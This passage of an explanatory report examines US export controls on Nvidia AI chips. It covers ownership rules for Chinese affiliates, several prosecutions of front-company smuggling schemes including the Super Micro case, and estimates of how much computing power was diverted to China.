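so the Affiliates Rule covers the company. It would also cover a Thai company that the Singapore company half owned, although the listed firms' economic interest there would be only 27.5 percent. If the Beijing firm reduced its stake to 19 percent, the total would be 49 percent, and neither the Singapore company nor the Thai one would be covered.

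The headquarters test probably doesn't cover this buyer, because its head office is in Singapore and its largest shareholder is Singaporean. BIS could perhaps argue that the Shenzhen firm is the ultimate parent if that firm appoints the managers, but would struggle to argue that a company has two ultimate parents.

A seller could have supplied the Singapore company even in October 2025, because BIS had issued a temporary license for sales to newly covered companies in Country Groups A:5 and A:6, and Singapore is in A:6. The license was to expire on either November 28 or December 1 (BIS gave both dates), but the suspension began before either date. The Singapore company could therefore probably have bought the servers without a license until November 2026, as long as they were not for its listed owners. Of the buyers in the table, the suspension helps this one most.

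#### The nominee

A nominee holds shares in their own name on someone else's behalf. This is legal in many countries, and people do it for privacy or convenience. Suppose an accountant in Kuala Lumpur is the only registered shareholder of a company that orders 100 servers. Under a private agreement, a firm in Shenzhen paid for the shares, receives the profits and tells the accountant how to vote.

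If the Shenzhen firm is unlisted, the Affiliates Rule does not apply. In principle, the sale still needs a license under the headquarters test, because the Shenzhen firm is arguably the company's ultimate parent and may be the real customer. But that test requires "knowledge", and the company's public records indicate an owner in Kuala Lumpur.

If the Shenzhen firm is listed, the Affiliates Rule probably applies, because the firm indirectly owns the company. But the rule does not define ownership or mention nominees, although BIS did worry about listed companies "obfuscating their ownership stakes". The accountant's lawyer could argue that the accountant owns the company and the Shenzhen firm only controls it, and under BIS's FAQs, control alone does not make the rule apply. The answer would depend on the private agreement, which the seller has presumably never seen.

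The suspension makes less difference here than for the Singapore company. A sale needs a license whenever a listed company is the purchaser or end user, even if another company signs the order. BIS also warns in its FAQs for the suspension period that any company acting as "an agent, a front, or a shell company" for a listed one is likely violating the EAR, whether or not the two are affiliated. BIS (2024) gave a similar warning about affiliates of certain sanctioned parties a year before the Affiliates Rule. The accountant's company therefore already risked breaking the law, even without an ownership percentage test.

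To enforce any of these provisions, BIS first has to establish who is behind the company. The private agreement would be the best evidence. Without it, investigators would have to show control through other evidence, such as records of who paid for the servers, who decided where they went and who used them. If the Shenzhen firm is listed, BIS could then hold the seller liable without proving what the seller knew. Otherwise, BIS would also need evidence of the seller's knowledge.

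That evidence might exist if engineers in Shenzhen had sent the server specifications from their work email addresses. But if every message came from Kuala Lumpur and the accountant's documents were consistent, the seller may not have violated the headquarters test. BIS would then have a case only against the accountant, the company and the Shenzhen firm, all outside the United States.

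## November 2025 to December 2026: prosecutions over front companies

To prove that a company in Malaysia bought AI servers for someone in China, investigators need evidence of who paid for the servers, who gave the instructions and where the servers went. Federal prosecutors say they have such evidence in five cases the Justice Department has announced since November 2025. In the largest, they accuse a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro Computer of diverting servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia that bought about $2.5 billion worth.

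Much of this is still only alleged, and the law presumes defendants innocent until they plead guilty or a court convicts them. Alan Hao Hsu, in Houston, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, in the Super Micro case, have pleaded guilty. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counts 14 defendants in five cases and mentions guilty pleas, judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence, but Sun's is the only plea it describes.

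A criminal conviction requires a willful violation. False paperwork helps prosecutors prove that a violation was willful, because someone who thought a sale was lawful would have had little reason to invent a customer for it.

The Justice Department had brought a similar case in August 2025, accusing Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, both 28, of exporting Nvidia chips without authorization through their California company, ALX Solutions. Al Jazeera's *US charges Chinese nationals with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China* describes at least 21 shipments to companies in Singapore and Malaysia. The alleged exports began in October 2022, the month BIS introduced the chip controls.

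### Janford Realtor in Tampa

On November 20, 2025, the Justice Department announced the arrest of four men over a Florida company called Janford Realtor. Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li ran the company, according to *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026). Prosecutors say Brian Raymond supplied chips through an electronics business in Alabama, and they charged Jing Chen as the fourth conspirator. The charges include export control violations, smuggling and money laundering. The department alleges that the conspiracy lasted from September 2023 to November 2025.

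Fox Business' *2 Americans, 2 Chinese nationals accused of illegally exporting Nvidia GPUs* reports, citing the indictment, that Janford never did any real estate business despite its name. Prosecutors allege that the defendants used the company to hide exports of GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips Nvidia sells for AI) to China, wrote fake contracts, and misled the authorities about where the chips were going. According to Fortune (2025), the route ran from Alabama through Malaysia and Thailand to recipients in China.

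The indictment covers four exports. The first two allegedly delivered 400 Nvidia A100 chips to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped the other two, which involved ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100 chips and 50 separate H200 chips, according to the Justice Department statement quoted in *Tech company CTO and others indicted for exporting Nvidia chips to China*. Dennis puts the payments from China at $3.89 million.

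The completed exports were fairly small. An A100 has a TPP of 4,992, against 15,832 for an H100, so the 400 chips had the combined computing power of

400 × 4,992 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 126 H100s,

or about 16 servers with eight H100s each. The two exports that failed would probably have added more computing power than the two that succeeded.

Fortune also reports that, according to the indictment, the Chinese military wanted such chips to design and test weapons. This explains why the United States controls the chips, but it is not evidence that a military laboratory received these 400.

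A property company ordering data center chips should make any seller suspicious, but if the allegations are true, this seller was part of the scheme and had no reason to investigate. Only a company further up the supply chain, such as the Alabama business's supplier, could have noticed a problem, and it may have seen only an American electronics company buying electronics.

### Hao Global and the related Houston cases

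Hsu, of Missouri City, Texas, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. The Justice Department made the case public in December. Dennis writes that Hsu bought H100 and H200 chips from a supplier in North Carolina and shipped them overseas labeled as "adapter modules" and "computer servers". The scheme involved $160 million worth of chips, a figure that includes attempted exports.

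Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in Houston, called Hao Global "a shell company that had virtually no assets or resources", according to Dennis. It is the clearest example of a shell company in these cases, and it was in Texas, not in Singapore or Kuala Lumpur, where people usually picture newly registered shells. An American shell helps the buyer because the supplier's sale is domestic. The North Carolina supplier did not have to declare a foreign customer to anyone, and the smuggler was the first person to fill in an export document.

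Prosecutors in Houston also charged Fanyue Gong, a Chinese citizen who owned a technology company in New York, with conspiring to smuggle chips. According to prosecutors, straw purchasers bought the chips by claiming to have customers in the United States or in countries such as Thailand. EconoTimes reports that people at a US warehouse allegedly removed Nvidia's markings and relabeled the goods with a made-up brand, SANDKYAN. Prosecutors charged Benlin Yuan, a Canadian who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Chinese IT company, with conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act. Yuan allegedly recruited people to inspect the relabeled chips and helped prepare a false explanation after US authorities detained some of the chips.

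### The attempted purchase through Thailand

In March 2026, prosecutors in Atlanta charged Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English with conspiring to commit smuggling and export control violations. According to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, they tried to get millions of dollars' worth of chips from a computer hardware company in California and ship them illegally to China through Thailand. The alleged conspiracy began in mid-2023, and the declared recipient was a company in Thailand, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*.

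Nvidia told CRN that the case showed its due diligence "works well", because the would-be smugglers had failed its checks and "did not receive GPUs from us". This is a fair point about these three buyers, but it is weaker evidence that Nvidia's checks work in general, since a buyer Nvidia turns away can try a reseller or order under another company's name.

### EarthMade Computer

Greg Lui, 38, owns EarthMade Computer, a Los Angeles-area company that sells servers and other equipment to businesses. Federal agents arrested Lui on October 1, 2026, two days after a grand jury indicted him on charges of smuggling, conspiring to violate export controls, and conspiring to launder money. The alleged exports took place in 2023 and 2024.

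According to the charges summarized in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026), EarthMade bought more than $300 million worth of controlled servers, sent them to Malaysia and Singapore, and filed documents that named permissible end users there. The servers then allegedly went to China without a license. Between January and October 2024, EarthMade received more than $176 million from two shipping companies in Malaysia. These payments are strange because shipping companies normally move goods for customers rather than buy them.

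In one transaction, Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million and had them shipped to Kuala Lumpur. According to the indictment, someone else in the scheme later told an official in Malaysia that the servers had gone on to a buyer in China.

The public charges do not name that buyer. In the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), an FBI official said that Lui had allegedly sold the technology to "the Chinese government". This goes further than the allegation about a buyer in China, which could be a private company. Kovar asked Lui and EarthMade for comment and reported no reply. The maximum prison sentence is 10 years for smuggling and 20 years for each conspiracy charge.

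Unlike Janford and Hao Global, EarthMade seems to have had a real business. Its website offered a wide range of Super Micro servers. A manufacturer that checked whether EarthMade existed and whether it normally sold such products would have confirmed both.

### The Super Micro case

Super Micro, based in San Jose, California, builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Prosecutors in Manhattan filed a sealed indictment on March 17, 2026, and made it public two days later, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). The indictment describes a publicly traded American server manufacturer without naming it, but news reports and the company's statements identify it as Super Micro.

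The original defendants were two Super Micro employees and an outside broker. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, 71, co-founded the company, sat on its board and was its senior vice president of business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, 53, was general manager of its Taiwan office. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes Sun, 44, as a broker and "fixer" who worked with both of them.

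#### The orders from Company-1

The declared buyer was a company in Southeast Asia that prosecutors call Company-1. They allege that Liaw and Chang told its executives which servers to order. Super Micro often assembled these in the United States and sent them to its facilities in Taiwan, which delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. Company-1 then had a logistics firm repack the servers in unmarked boxes and ship them to China.

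Super Micro's staff had to approve the orders. The defendants and Company-1 allegedly gave them false documents naming Company-1 as the end user. Super Micro would not have needed a license if Company-1 had really been the end user, had no Chinese parent, and was outside the restricted countries. No one involved had a license to send the servers to China.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The March announcement alleges that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. Those servers contained B200 and H200 chips, according to Dennis. News reports often give $2.5 billion as the amount diverted, and prosecutors describe the scheme as being that size, but the $510 million allegation is more specific, and the announcement does not say that all the servers went to China.

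About a fifth of the two-year total allegedly went to China in a few weeks. The AI Diffusion Rule may help explain the timing. Until mid-May, exporters expected the rule to require licenses for exports to nearly all of Southeast Asia, and an application would have drawn the government's attention to Company-1. The Justice Department did not offer this explanation and said only that the scheme became "more brazen over time".

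#### The replica servers

By August 2025, Super Micro's compliance team wanted to see the servers that Company-1 had bought, but they had already gone to China. Prosecutors allege that the defendants set out thousands of non-working replicas where Company-1 was supposedly storing the servers.

The compliance team recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes. At the price per server in the EarthMade case, they would cost about $590 million, and servers with newer chips would cost more. EconoTimes also reports an allegation that one auditor was away at the time, staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia. If so, the audit had a conflict of interest in addition to the replicas, because the auditor was a guest of the company under inspection or one like it.

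The US Commerce Department planned its own inspection of Company-1's purchases a few months later, on December 19, 2025. The day before, surveillance cameras at a warehouse Company-1 rented recorded Sun and others preparing some of the same replicas, using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial number stickers and moving them between boxes and machines. Prosecutors say Sun then answered questions while posing as an assistant at a law firm that represented the buyer.

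Both inspections were meant to confirm that the declared buyer still had the servers. An inspector who counts machines and compares serial numbers can find a missing server, but may not notice that a server has been replaced with a copy.

#### Shao, Megaspeed and the alleged military ties

On December 8, 2026, prosecutors released a superseding indictment, which replaces the earlier one in the case. It adds a Chinese businessman, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, and alleges that some of the diverted servers were for Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore, and its customers, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026).

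The Commerce Department had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, and Nvidia put it on a no-sell list in June 2025. According to KSL's *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips*, the indictment alleges that Megaspeed "purports to provide legitimate cloud computing services" while helping to divert Nvidia technology to China. Oreskovic (2026), in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*, writes that this appears to be the first time US law enforcement has officially linked the company to chip smuggling. Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed, although a criminal investigation continues, and they have not accused its former head, who is apparently the "Owner-1" in the indictment.

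Shao allegedly financed the purchase of servers for Megaspeed and its customers and coordinated their shipment to China. Prosecutors say he used his own companies as a front so the orders would not appear to come from Megaspeed or China.

The alleged military ties involve both Shao's businesses and the customers. The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026) reports that, according to the indictment, the electronics company he owns and runs is affiliated with both Megaspeed and the Chinese military. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) adds that one of his companies develops components for missile and radar systems. The customers allegedly included a Chinese conglomerate with ties to the military, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to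 send Nvidia servers* (2026).

The second kind matters more for export controls because it concerns who received the chips. But "ties" could mean anything from a few supply contracts to direct control, and large Chinese industrial groups often do both civilian and military work. The allegation does not establish that anyone used these servers for weapons.

#### How the orders allegedly got around the compliance hold

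Inquisitr gives the fullest account, drawing on the indictment and Associated Press reporting. Super Micro put a compliance hold on Megaspeed in late February 2025. Prosecutors say Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed was not a customer because it could not pass Super Micro's checks. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers for Shao, and texted that Megaspeed was the real buyer.

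Liaw kept in touch with Shao. On about April 1, Liaw thanked Shao for "bringing big business", and in July, after Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, he asked Shao to order 256 servers quickly. Liaw also sent Shao a screenshot of an October 2025 *New York Times* article about Megaspeed's former head, with a headline about whether China was buying banned Nvidia chips. Such messages could help prosecutors show that the defendants understood what they were doing, although the defense has not yet given its account of them.

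The hold was stricter than the license rules. If Megaspeed had no Chinese parent and kept the servers in Singapore, Super Micro could have supplied it without a license at the time. Super Micro evidently did not trust Megaspeed enough to do so. The hold was sensible and seems to have worked as long as Megaspeed ordered in its own name. But an order from a Japanese company would not have triggered it unless someone told the compliance team who was behind the order, and the executive who allegedly knew was arranging it.

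#### Replies and current status

Liaw pleaded not guilty on April 1, 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026), and is due in court on May 3, 2027. Liaw's lawyers declined to comment on the new indictment. Chang and Shao are fugitives. The Associated Press, in the report carried by KSL, said that Shao is probably in China and that it could not establish whether Shao had a lawyer.

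MLex's *Supermicro consultant pleads guilty in US* cites unsealed court documents to confirm Sun's guilty plea. The Straits Times dates the plea to October 2026, while EconoTimes refers to a November 12 plea agreement covering four counts. The agreement requires Sun to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask. Sun is in home detention in New York and will be sentenced on September 8, 2027.

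Liaw, Chang and Shao each face three conspiracy charges: conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act, to smuggle goods out of the United States, and to defraud the United States. The first carries up to 20 years in prison and the other two up to five each. The fraud charge covers deceiving an agency so that it cannot do its job, even if the government loses no money. The staged inspection is an obvious example of such deception.

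Super Micro has not been charged. In March, it said that the alleged conduct violated its policies and that it was cooperating with investigators, according to the news agency UNB. Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro fires several employees following investigation* reports that, after an internal investigation, the company fired several employees and said senior management had not known about the transactions. Liaw was a senior vice president and a director, so that statement can only refer to the rest of senior management. In December, the company blamed "three rogue individuals" for subverting its compliance process.

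*Super Micro Gets Swept Up in Spreading Nvidia Scandal* (Duprey, 2026) reports that Super Micro had also said in November that Megaspeed was "never a customer". This is compatible with the new indictment. Sun allegedly told Liaw the same thing, and the servers could have reached Megaspeed and its customers through companies that were Super Micro customers.

Megaspeed did not immediately respond to The Straits Times. It had said in November that it conducts "legitimate and lawful business" and has procedures for complying with US export controls. It has also said it is carrying out an internal inquiry.

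Nvidia says it is cooperating with the government, and prosecutors have not accused it or its chief executive, Jensen Huang, of taking part. A week before the new indictment, Huang told Congress he had seen no evidence that Megaspeed had diverted chips, but promised to "get to the bottom" of the matter. Nvidia has since delayed its quarterly report while it examines possible export control violations.

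Huang also testified that diversion was hard for Nvidia to control because it probably happened at the level of the "customer's customer's customer". This matches the alleged Company-1 scheme, in which Nvidia supplied Super Micro, Super Micro supplied Company-1, and Company-1 supplied buyers in China. This distance makes it plausible that Nvidia did not know about the diversion, but it is weaker evidence that Nvidia could not have found out. Nvidia could, for example, require its direct customers to report who receives their servers, although in this case the report might well have passed through Liaw.

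### Where the false statements entered and what exposed them

The table compares the alleged schemes. It has two rows for the Super Micro case because the orders through Company-1 and those for Megaspeed involved different intermediaries.

| Case | Where the false statement entered | Check that failed | What exposed it, or the main public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janford | Contracts and export papers | The seller's check, because the supplier was allegedly involved | Agents stopped two of the four exports |
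| Houston | Labels on the goods and, in Gong's case, claims about the customer | The supplier's check on a domestic buyer | US authorities detained some of the chips |
| Thailand | The attempted purchase from a hardware company | None, according to Nvidia | Nvidia says the buyers failed its checks |
| EarthMade | Export documents naming end users in Malaysia and Singapore | Review of the export documents | Payments from shipping companies and a statement to a Malaysian official |
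| Super Micro: Company-1 | Documents given to the manufacturer's own staff | Approval of the orders and the August 2025 audit | Warehouse video and encrypted messages |
| Super Micro: Megaspeed | Orders placed through other companies | The compliance hold, which covered only Megaspeed's name | Text messages between the defendants |

The last column may not show what started each investigation, because prosecutors have to describe the evidence for a charge but rarely say what first made them suspicious. The warehouse video is powerful evidence against Sun, but the Commerce Department had arranged an inspection by then, so something else must have drawn its attention to Company-1, possibly a tip, shipping data or a routine selection. Likewise, investigators may have known about EarthMade's servers before anyone spoke to the Malaysian official.

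In three of the five cases, someone on the seller's side was allegedly part of the scheme: Raymond in Alabama, Lui at EarthMade, and Liaw and Chang at Super Micro. This is a serious problem for rules that depend on what a seller knows, because red flags only help if the person who sees them wants to avoid an illegal sale. More guidance on recognizing shell companies would not have stopped a seller who already knew who the customer was.

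Such guidance can still help the honest people around a dishonest seller, and their checks can produce evidence even when they fail to stop a shipment. Super Micro's compliance staff blocked Megaspeed and audited Company-1, so the defendants allegedly had to find another buyer and set up thousands of replicas. This took time and involved more people, one of whom has agreed to cooperate with prosecutors.

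Most of the routes also exploited a gap in the license rules. EconoTimes reports that in a Los Angeles case, shipments labeled for Malaysia or Singapore appeared to have valid paperwork when they left the United States, because neither destination then required a license. Without a government review before shipment, the false statement only had to satisfy a supplier, a carrier or a customs officer, none of whom would normally investigate the customer's customers. BIS introduced a license requirement for both countries in November 2026.

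### Why these cases cannot show how common each route is

The public knows only about the schemes that investigators detected and prosecutors decided to charge. The number of known cases for any route is therefore roughly the number of schemes that used it multiplied by the chance of being caught and charged, which probably varies widely between routes.

Suppose that 100 schemes go through resellers in the United States and 10 percent of them lead to charges. Another 400 use only companies abroad, and 1 percent of those lead to charges. The public record would then contain

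100 × 0.10 = 10 cases with American resellers and 400 × 0.01 = 4 without them,

although the second route is four times as common. These numbers are invented, but the bias is probably real. American investigators can subpoena a bank in California, search a warehouse in Texas and arrest a suspect in Florida. If a Taiwanese factory builds the servers and a Singapore company orders them for a buyer in Shenzhen, much of the evidence is beyond their direct reach.

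Prosecutors outside the United States have also brought cases. In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips had entered China, according to EconoTimes.

It also leaves out purchases that the government did not treat as crimes. Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries may have bought many chips openly between May 2025 and May 2026, when sellers disagreed about whether the headquarters test still applied. None of the five cases involves such a sale. A prosecutor would have trouble proving a willful violation when some of the administration's officials thought the sales were legal.

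Charges also come long after the alleged conduct. Lui's alleged exports ended in 2024, but the indictment came in September 2026. The cases announced so far mostly concern purchases from 2023 to 2025, and smugglers may have changed their methods since then.

A single new case can also change the apparent pattern. The Super Micro indictment in March 2026 described purchases more than 15 times as large as the $160 million in the Hao Global case, the largest until then, and alleged help from inside a major manufacturer. From the earlier cases alone, one might have concluded that the typical smuggler was a small American company with few assets.

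Adding up the dollar amounts does not show how many chips reached China. Dennis's sum of roughly $974 million for four of the cases combines payments Janford received, the value of chips Hao Global exported or tried to export, the full value of EarthMade's alleged scheme, and only the $510 million part of the Super Micro case. Replacing that last figure with Company-1's total purchases of $2.5 billion would raise the sum to nearly $3 billion without any new information about deliveries to China.

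## Estimates of how many chips have been diverted to China

By the end of 2025, smugglers had probably moved AI chips with the computing power of about 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, is 90 percent confident that the figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The US government does not seem to have published an estimate.

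This figure covers chips physically brought into China without a license. People often confuse these with chips that Chinese companies' subsidiaries bought abroad, chips that Chinese companies rent over the internet, and chips exported to China under a license. Only the smuggled chips are clearly diverted. Renting was generally legal before the November 2026 rule, and the legality of the subsidiaries' purchases between May 2025 and May 2026 is disputed.

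To compare chip models, researchers convert them to H100 equivalents (H100e) by dividing each chip's peak speed at 8-bit precision by the H100's. An A100 counts as about 0.3, an H200 as 1 and a newer B200 as about 2.5.

### The CNAS estimate for 2024

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Grunewald and Fist wrote the study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington. In an earlier paper, CNAS (2023) guessed that hundreds of chips, or perhaps a few thousand, would reach China in 2023.

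The 2025 study draws on reporting by six news outlets, which described single orders of up to 4,800 chips. Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 57 listings for controlled servers and 75 for individual graphics cards. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing. If every listing had that much stock, the total would be about 100,000 chips. But sellers stated quantities on only one of the three sites, some listings were probably fake, and the largest sales probably never appear online. Grunewald and Fist treat the listings mainly as evidence that a market exists.

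They produced the estimate with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a random value for each uncertain number from a plausible range and calculates the result. In the main scenario, between 38 and 150 vendors each sell between 17 and 1,000 chips a month, which they buy through shell companies abroad. The middle of each range, on a logarithmic scale, is about 75 vendors and 130 chips, which gives

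75 × 130 × 12 = 117,000 chips a year,

not far from the published median.

The estimate's weak point is its figure for sales per vendor. The cases in news reports average only about 200 chips per vendor per year, which is the bottom of the range. At that rate, 75 vendors would sell just 15,000 chips a year. Grunewald and Fist allowed for much higher sales because a few very large sellers could account for most of the trade. This is reasonable, but it means that no reporter has described most of the 140,000 chips.

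The simulation also includes a scenario in which smugglers set up real cloud companies in Asia, order 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year through each, and send at least 40 percent on to China. Grunewald and Fist gave this a 20 percent chance of happening alongside the small vendors. In hindsight that looks low, because the largest allegations since then involve a few companies that bought tens of thousands of chips each.

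### Estimates from 2026

Epoch AI made one estimate from chips leaving the legitimate supply chain and another from chips on sale in China, then combined them.

The diversion estimate starts with a list of alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 157,000 chips or 282,000 H100e. Half of that is Company-1, the buyer in the Super Micro case, at 141,000 H100e. Another 111,000 comes from 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not find when it audited Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of Company-1's servers reached China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. It then multiplies by about 0.8 to allow for false or exaggerated reports, and divides by the share of smuggling that becomes known, for which its median is about 25 percent. A rough version with the middle values is

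(0.75 × 141,000 + 0.5 × 111,000 + 30,000) × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000 H100e.

The full simulation gives a median of 530,000.

The detection rate matters more than anything else in this calculation. Epoch AI took it partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not resemble chip smuggling very closely. With a rate of 10 percent, the rough version gives 1.5 million H100e, and with 80 percent it gives about 190,000. (Epoch AI's own upper limit is 80 percent in the main text but 60 percent in a note.)

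The resale estimate multiplies the number of vendors by the sales per vendor, as the CNAS study does, then adds an amount for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. Its median is 700,000 H100 equivalents (H100e).

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that 452,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) were diverted to China through 2025. It counts each of the 140,000 chips in CNAS's estimate for 2024 as one H100 and adds 312,000 H100e from a new simulation for 2025. The Super Micro indictment raised the simulation's 2025 estimate by 30 percent, from 240,000 H100e.

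The three estimates agree fairly well, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems because ChinaTalk reuses the CNAS result and Epoch AI reuses part of the CNAS method.

*No Red Flags*, by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a much higher figure, reporting that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* converts this to as many as 1.5 million chips, or one kilowatt per chip. A B200 uses about that much by itself, without the rest of the server or the cooling, so the number of chips is probably lower if many are B200s. The figure may also include most of 2026, which the other estimates leave out. It is hard to check because SemiAnalysis relies partly on private sources and reserves much of its data for subscribers.

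### The four quantities in one unit

The table gives the available figures for each quantity, with Chinese-made chips and earlier legal imports for comparison.

| Quantity | Estimate (H100e) | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled into China, through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | Epoch AI |
| Smuggled into China, through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | ChinaTalk |
| Bought by Chinese subsidiaries abroad | No separate estimate | | |
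| Accessed remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | ChinaTalk |
| H200s delivered under the new licenses, by November 2026 | 40,000 | Not given | Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* |
| Earlier legal imports, such as the A800 and H20 | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | ChinaTalk |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | ChinaTalk |

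The only public figure for the subsidiaries, "hundreds of thousands" of chips, comes from one unnamed person in the industry. Some of those chips are probably already in the row for remote access, because ChinaTalk includes data centers that Chinese companies built abroad. Adding a separate number for subsidiaries would count those chips twice.

The estimate for remote access is also the least certain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* calculates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 are available to rent. If Chinese customers rented a tenth of them, that would be about 900,000 H100e, but nobody outside the cloud companies knows the real share. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American providers, and none would say. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a US agency was still mapping these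 rentals in August.

### Compared with China's computing power

ChinaTalk estimates the computing power available to China, including remote access, at about 2.8 million H100e. Smuggled chips make up 16 percent of that total and 25 percent of the chips inside China. Epoch AI's higher figure would raise the second share to about a third. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together provide almost half of China's AI computing power, and ChinaTalk's figures give 52 percent.

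Smuggling has therefore brought in between half and three quarters as much computing power as Chinese chipmakers have produced. Some of the domestic production may also depend on diversion. Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e produced domestically, and many of its processors probably contain the dies that TSMC made for Sophgo. Grunewald and Fist calculate that two to three million of these dies would be enough for 750,000 to 1.125 million Huawei Ascend 910C processors.

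Chinese companies would struggle to replace the smuggled chips with their own. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory. But smuggling has not brought China close to the United States in AI computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI computing power produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Epoch AI doubts that smuggling could supply the millions of chips Chinese companies would need to significantly close the gap with the largest American cloud companies.

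### How much the prosecuted cases account for

Four of the cases on Epoch AI's list led to US charges: Super Micro, Hao Global, ALX Solutions and Janford. Together they come to about 144,500 H100e, or 22 percent of the 660,000. Company-1 accounts for nearly all of this. Counting only the $510 million worth of servers that prosecutors specifically say went to China, and assuming the same mix of chips, lowers the share to about 5 percent.

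Two more cases on the list, Li Ming and Aperia, would add 15,600 H100 equivalents. Their combined value is $390 million, the same amount as in a server fraud case that prosecutors brought in Singapore. The EarthMade charges came after Epoch AI's report. At the server price in the EarthMade indictment, $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers, or about 8,500 chips if each server held eight.

Epoch AI estimated the total partly by assuming that about a quarter of smuggling becomes known, so known cases were bound to make up a substantial share of it. These percentages therefore do not independently measure how well enforcement works.

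### What the evidence can show

Trade statistics are the best independent check on these estimates. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At Company-1's average price per chip, the $3.2 billion gap would pay for about 100,000 chips. Smuggling could easily produce such a gap, because selling these chips is legal in China, so the importer there has no reason to lie to customs, while the exporter in Malaysia does.

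Mismatches can also have innocent causes. Nanos and colleagues explain that China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them. This helps explain why China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports to China. The data also include ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China. Nanos and colleagues therefore look at the average price, which in 2026 was $350,000 to $450,000 for servers from Malaysia and Indonesia, far more than ordinary servers cost. They estimate that the trade visible in public statistics was worth at least $11 billion in 2026. The price is good evidence that many of the servers were AI servers, but it does not show which chips they contained or who used them.

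Mislabeled servers may not be recorded as servers. In October 2026, Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million worth of servers declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). The shipment's value is less than half a percent of the gap that Juniewicz found.

Resale prices are a sign of how scarce chips are, but they reveal little about volume. Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips in 2024 cost not much more than legal ones in the United States and arrived within weeks, which suggests a steady supply. But markups varied widely. In Epoch AI's list, one broker sold $180 million worth of chips for $230 million, while another charged about twice the original price. Sales contracts are more useful for measuring volume. Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China* describes a Financial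 Times investigation that used contracts to find $1 billion of smuggled chips in three months of 2025. Epoch AI converts this to about 44,000 H100e.

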